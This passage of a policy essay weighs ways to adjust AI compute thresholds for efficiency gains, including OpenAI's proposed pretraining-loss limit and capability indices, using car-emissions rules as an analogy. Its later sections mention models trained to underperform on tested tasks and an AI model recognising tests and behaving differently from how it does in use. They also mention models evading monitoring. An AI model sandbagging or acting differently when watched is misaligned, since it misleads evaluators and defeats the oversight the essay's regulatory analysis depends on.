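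A compute threshold should be adjusted by the efficiency gain for training runs near the new, lower threshold. An improvement that helps a frontier model may do little for a $650 training run, so the threshold of 4.6 × 10^20 in the bottom row of the table is probably far too low, even if efficiency at the frontier did grow 60-fold a year.

Estimates of efficiency also depend on which ability researchers hold constant. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures of progress and found that three had sped up, apparently because of models that reason at length before answering. Those three lean towards mathematics and programming, where software can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Some of the gain on the other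 three comes from computing used to answer questions, which researchers estimating training efficiency can easily attribute to training by mistake.

### Four ways to adjust the trigger

| Option | Who measures | When the value exists |
|---|---|---|
| Line that falls on a schedule | The developer counts its operations, and nobody measures efficiency | Years ahead |
| Certified efficiency factor | An outside body, using developers' data | Before training for an industry-wide factor, after trial runs for a firm's own |
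| Line tied to the best current models | A regulator that surveys developers | Before the year in which it applies |
| Measured result | The developer or outside evaluators | After pretraining for loss, after all training for a benchmark index |

### A line that falls on a schedule

A legislature could write the reductions into the law, for example by dividing the compute threshold by three every year. Congress did something similar with the gas guzzler tax, whose table became stricter each year until 1986. France announced its first cuts in CO2 thresholds in advance and soon found them too slow.

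Any error in the assumed rate compounds. If the schedule assumes that efficiency grows 3-fold a year and it grows 6-fold, the threshold will be 8 times too high after three years and 32 times too high after five. The RAC's assumption about piston speed was wrong by a factor of nearly three after about thirty years, while this schedule would be wrong by that much in less than two.

The true rate is also unlikely to stay constant. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that one of OpenAI's internal measures of progress has improved about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 until then. A schedule written in 2023 could hardly have anticipated either change.

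If the schedule lowers the threshold too fast, the law will soon cover people nobody meant to regulate. A threshold that fell 6-fold a year from 2023 would be about 2 × 10^21 FLOP in 2029, or $3,000 of computing at the same price. The law would then need a revenue test or a floor on the threshold.

A developer could stay under a compute threshold that falls on a schedule in the same ways as under a fixed one, such as by using distillation. It could also stay under the threshold unintentionally, by improving its algorithms faster than the schedule assumes.

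Barnett considers a more drastic solution, an international regime that would restrict research into better algorithms so that a compute limit would continue to limit capability. The equivalent for cars would be protecting a tax on engine displacement by banning work on turbochargers. Barnett accepts that such restrictions may be hard to enforce and verify, particularly once AI systems can do the research themselves.

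### A certified efficiency factor

The law could instead keep the threshold at 10^26 effective FLOP and let an outside body set the efficiency multiplier A. A single multiplier for the whole industry would resemble a global warming potential, which the IPCC publishes and governments hold fixed for an agreed period. But methane's 100-year global warming potential has risen by only a third since 1990, while A triples in a year by even the lowest estimate. A is also harder to measure independently than methane's properties, because developers keep their best algorithms secret.

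An industry-wide factor would be wrong by different amounts for different firms. McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, an average factor would undercount Anthropic's models and overcount those of less efficient firms. Similarly, the RAC rating's error was larger for some engines than for others.

A separate factor for each firm would be fairer but easier to manipulate. The certifier would have to choose a standard training method from 2023 and work out how much compute it needs to match the new model. A developer that wants a low factor could help tune the old method until it performs better than anyone managed in 2023. It could also argue for comparing the methods at small scale, where the factor may be lower. With Davidson's invented figures, a factor of 1.1, measured on small models, would put a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP at 5.5 × 10^25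 effective FLOP, below the threshold. A factor of 4 would put the same run at 2 × 10^26, above the threshold.

Neither trick requires false data. Carmakers likewise gained from high WLTP values in 2020 because those values set their later targets. The Commission's fix was to use measured values instead of declared ones. That would help here only if someone other than the developer ran the comparison.

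Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations in the company, with about as much access as its internal risk assessors have. The plan concerns other measures, including how much AI research is done by AI, but evaluators with that access could also check an efficiency factor.

### A line tied to the best current models

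A regulator could follow Japan's Top Runner program by surveying the year's leading models and setting the next threshold at the least compute any of them used. If three frontier models used 2 × 10^26, 8 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the new threshold would be 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The regulator would not have to estimate A, and developers would know the threshold before they started training.

A developer could keep its most efficient model out of the survey by not releasing it. In Japan, a manufacturer that held back a product lost sales. An AI company would also lose sales, but it could still use the unreleased model for its own research, so the survey would have to cover internal models.

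A rule that covered, for example, the ten most capable models would not use compute at all. But *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) points out that ranks depend on how often companies release models. A company could release ten slightly different versions of its best model and push every older one out of the top ten, including any that were still dangerous. Even if no company did this, a relative threshold would share a weakness with Top Runner, whose targets depend on what firms sell and not on the harm those products do. The threshold would cover about as many models if all of them were harmless as if all were dangerous.

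AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a relative rule based on dates. Companies could use a model to automate AI research only if it had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months before. A date is much easier to check than efficiency, although a company that keeps updating a model could argue about when its training finished.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

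Regulators could also stop correcting compute and measure a result. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one, pretraining loss, in November 2026. It measures how badly a pretrained model predicts the next token in text it has not seen:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln pₜ

Here T is the number of tokens in the test text and pₜ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so this model's perplexity would be 2.

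In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that perplexity tracks the main source of progress in AI. Pachocki asks developers to agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not to cross a limit until they have reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on test text taken from OpenAI's own code.

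Loss has one large advantage over compute as a trigger. A better pretraining algorithm reaches a lower loss with the same compute, so a limit on loss corrects for the efficiency gain without anyone having to estimate A.

Kaplan replied on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out. The most serious is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

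Kaplan also thinks that a developer could change its training to make its loss worse, at almost no cost and without weakening the finished model. For example, if the test text is code, the developer might leave some code out of pretraining and teach it later. Some carmakers did much the same when they began WLTP tests with a depleted battery, because a worse result would loosen their future targets.

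The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Europe's CO2 taxes similarly moved buyers to diesels, which emitted more nitrogen oxides. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds, drawing on Anthropic's response, that laboratories could use the time under a limit to find better training methods.

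These objections are strongest against a limit based on loss alone, which is not quite what Pachocki proposed. Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies because developers split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one developer divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. The second model would appear to have reached Pachocki's window, while the first would appear far from it. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, but each company also uses its own test text. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes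 Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

A low loss doesn't guarantee correct answers either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity can favour the less accurate of two models if that model is more confident. On ten questions with two possible answers each, a model that gives every right answer a 51% chance gets all ten right, with an average loss of 0.67. A second model that gives nine of the right answers a 99% chance and the tenth a 20% chance gets one wrong, but its average loss is 0.17.

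### Capability indices and the missing scale

A benchmark index measures the finished model, so it includes the gains from reinforcement learning. AI Futures Project suggests a cap based on a single measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some private tests to make gaming harder and outside evaluators to run them. The index combines many benchmarks by assuming that a model's score on each one follows an S-shaped curve:

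score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

Here c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. If a is 1, a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty scores 27%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. Software finds the values of a, c and d that best fit all the results.

Lewis objects that the choice of curve determines how large each step in capability appears, and that other curves fit the data about as well. A rise from 130 to 140 on the index therefore need not be the same amount of progress as a rise from 140 to 150. Lewis argues that every available measure, including loss, has this problem, and that capability, unlike temperature, has no true scale. Scores can also change when the index is rescaled. GPT-5 first scored 2.7 and now scores 150 because Epoch AI changed the scale. A law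 that used the index would have to name an edition, as climate treaties do with GWPs.

This is a strong argument against using a chart of index scores to measure how fast AI is progressing, but a weaker one against using the scores to set a threshold. A rule that covers every model at least as capable as GPT-5 requires only a ranking of models, which Lewis thinks benchmarks roughly preserve. Calculating effective compute also requires only finding the point at which an old method and a new one perform equally well. The harder problem is that different measures rank models differently, as loss and Anthropic's index did with GPT-4.5 and o3, so a regulator still has to choose which abilities count.

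A developer could lower a model's score by training it to do badly on the tested tasks, or by adding a useful tool only after the test. Private benchmarks make the first method harder because the developer doesn't know the questions. But a model could still detect that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's software did.

### Where the comparison with cars fails

Volkswagen's engineers had to write code to recognise a test, but an AI model may learn to recognise one without anybody intending it. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase. An investigator who finds that a model behaves differently inside and outside a test therefore could not assume that the developer had cheated.

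Car tests are repeatable, and regulators know what they are looking for. Nitrogen dioxide, for example, irritated lungs long before anyone set a limit for it. An AI model may have a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to test for. Pachocki says he does not know which capabilities will appear in the next range of loss. The score that Jacobsen and colleagues used to judge proxies for car emissions requires data on the actual damage each product does, and no such data exist for a catastrophe that has never happened.

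Models can also change after release, because users can connect them to new tools, train them further or let them reason for longer. Barnett warns that longer reasoning alone might raise a model's abilities to dangerous levels. An ageing car may pollute more, but it does not start emitting new kinds of pollutants. A manufacturer can also recall a car, but anyone with a copy of a model's parameters (about a terabyte for the largest open models) can keep running it.

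Damage from cars also adds up across millions of vehicles, so a rule that misjudges a few car models may still work well on average. But a single AI model could do most of the harm that a law is meant to prevent, so a rule that works well on average could still fail by misjudging that one model.

### How much error a filter can tolerate

Some of these differences matter less if compute only selects models for closer examination. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend using compute as an "initial filter" and capability tests as the main trigger for additional safety measures. They would use risk estimates to help set the capability levels, but consider those estimates too unreliable to be the only basis for decisions.

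A model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would count as 2.7 × 10^26 effective FLOP if efficiency has grown 3-fold a year since 2023, and as 2.2 × 10^27 if it has grown 6-fold a year. A tax proportional to effective compute would be eight times higher on the second estimate. A filter set at 10^26 effective FLOP would send the model to the same review on either estimate. The choice of estimate would matter only for models trained that year with between 4.6 × 10^23 and 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the regulator could include those too if the first check took little effort.

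The reply is weaker for models that the filter misses, since nobody reviews them. It also does not defend rules that set limits instead of filtering models for review, such as a ban on training above a threshold, as in the regime Barnett describes, or a halt to development at a given loss, as Pachocki proposes.
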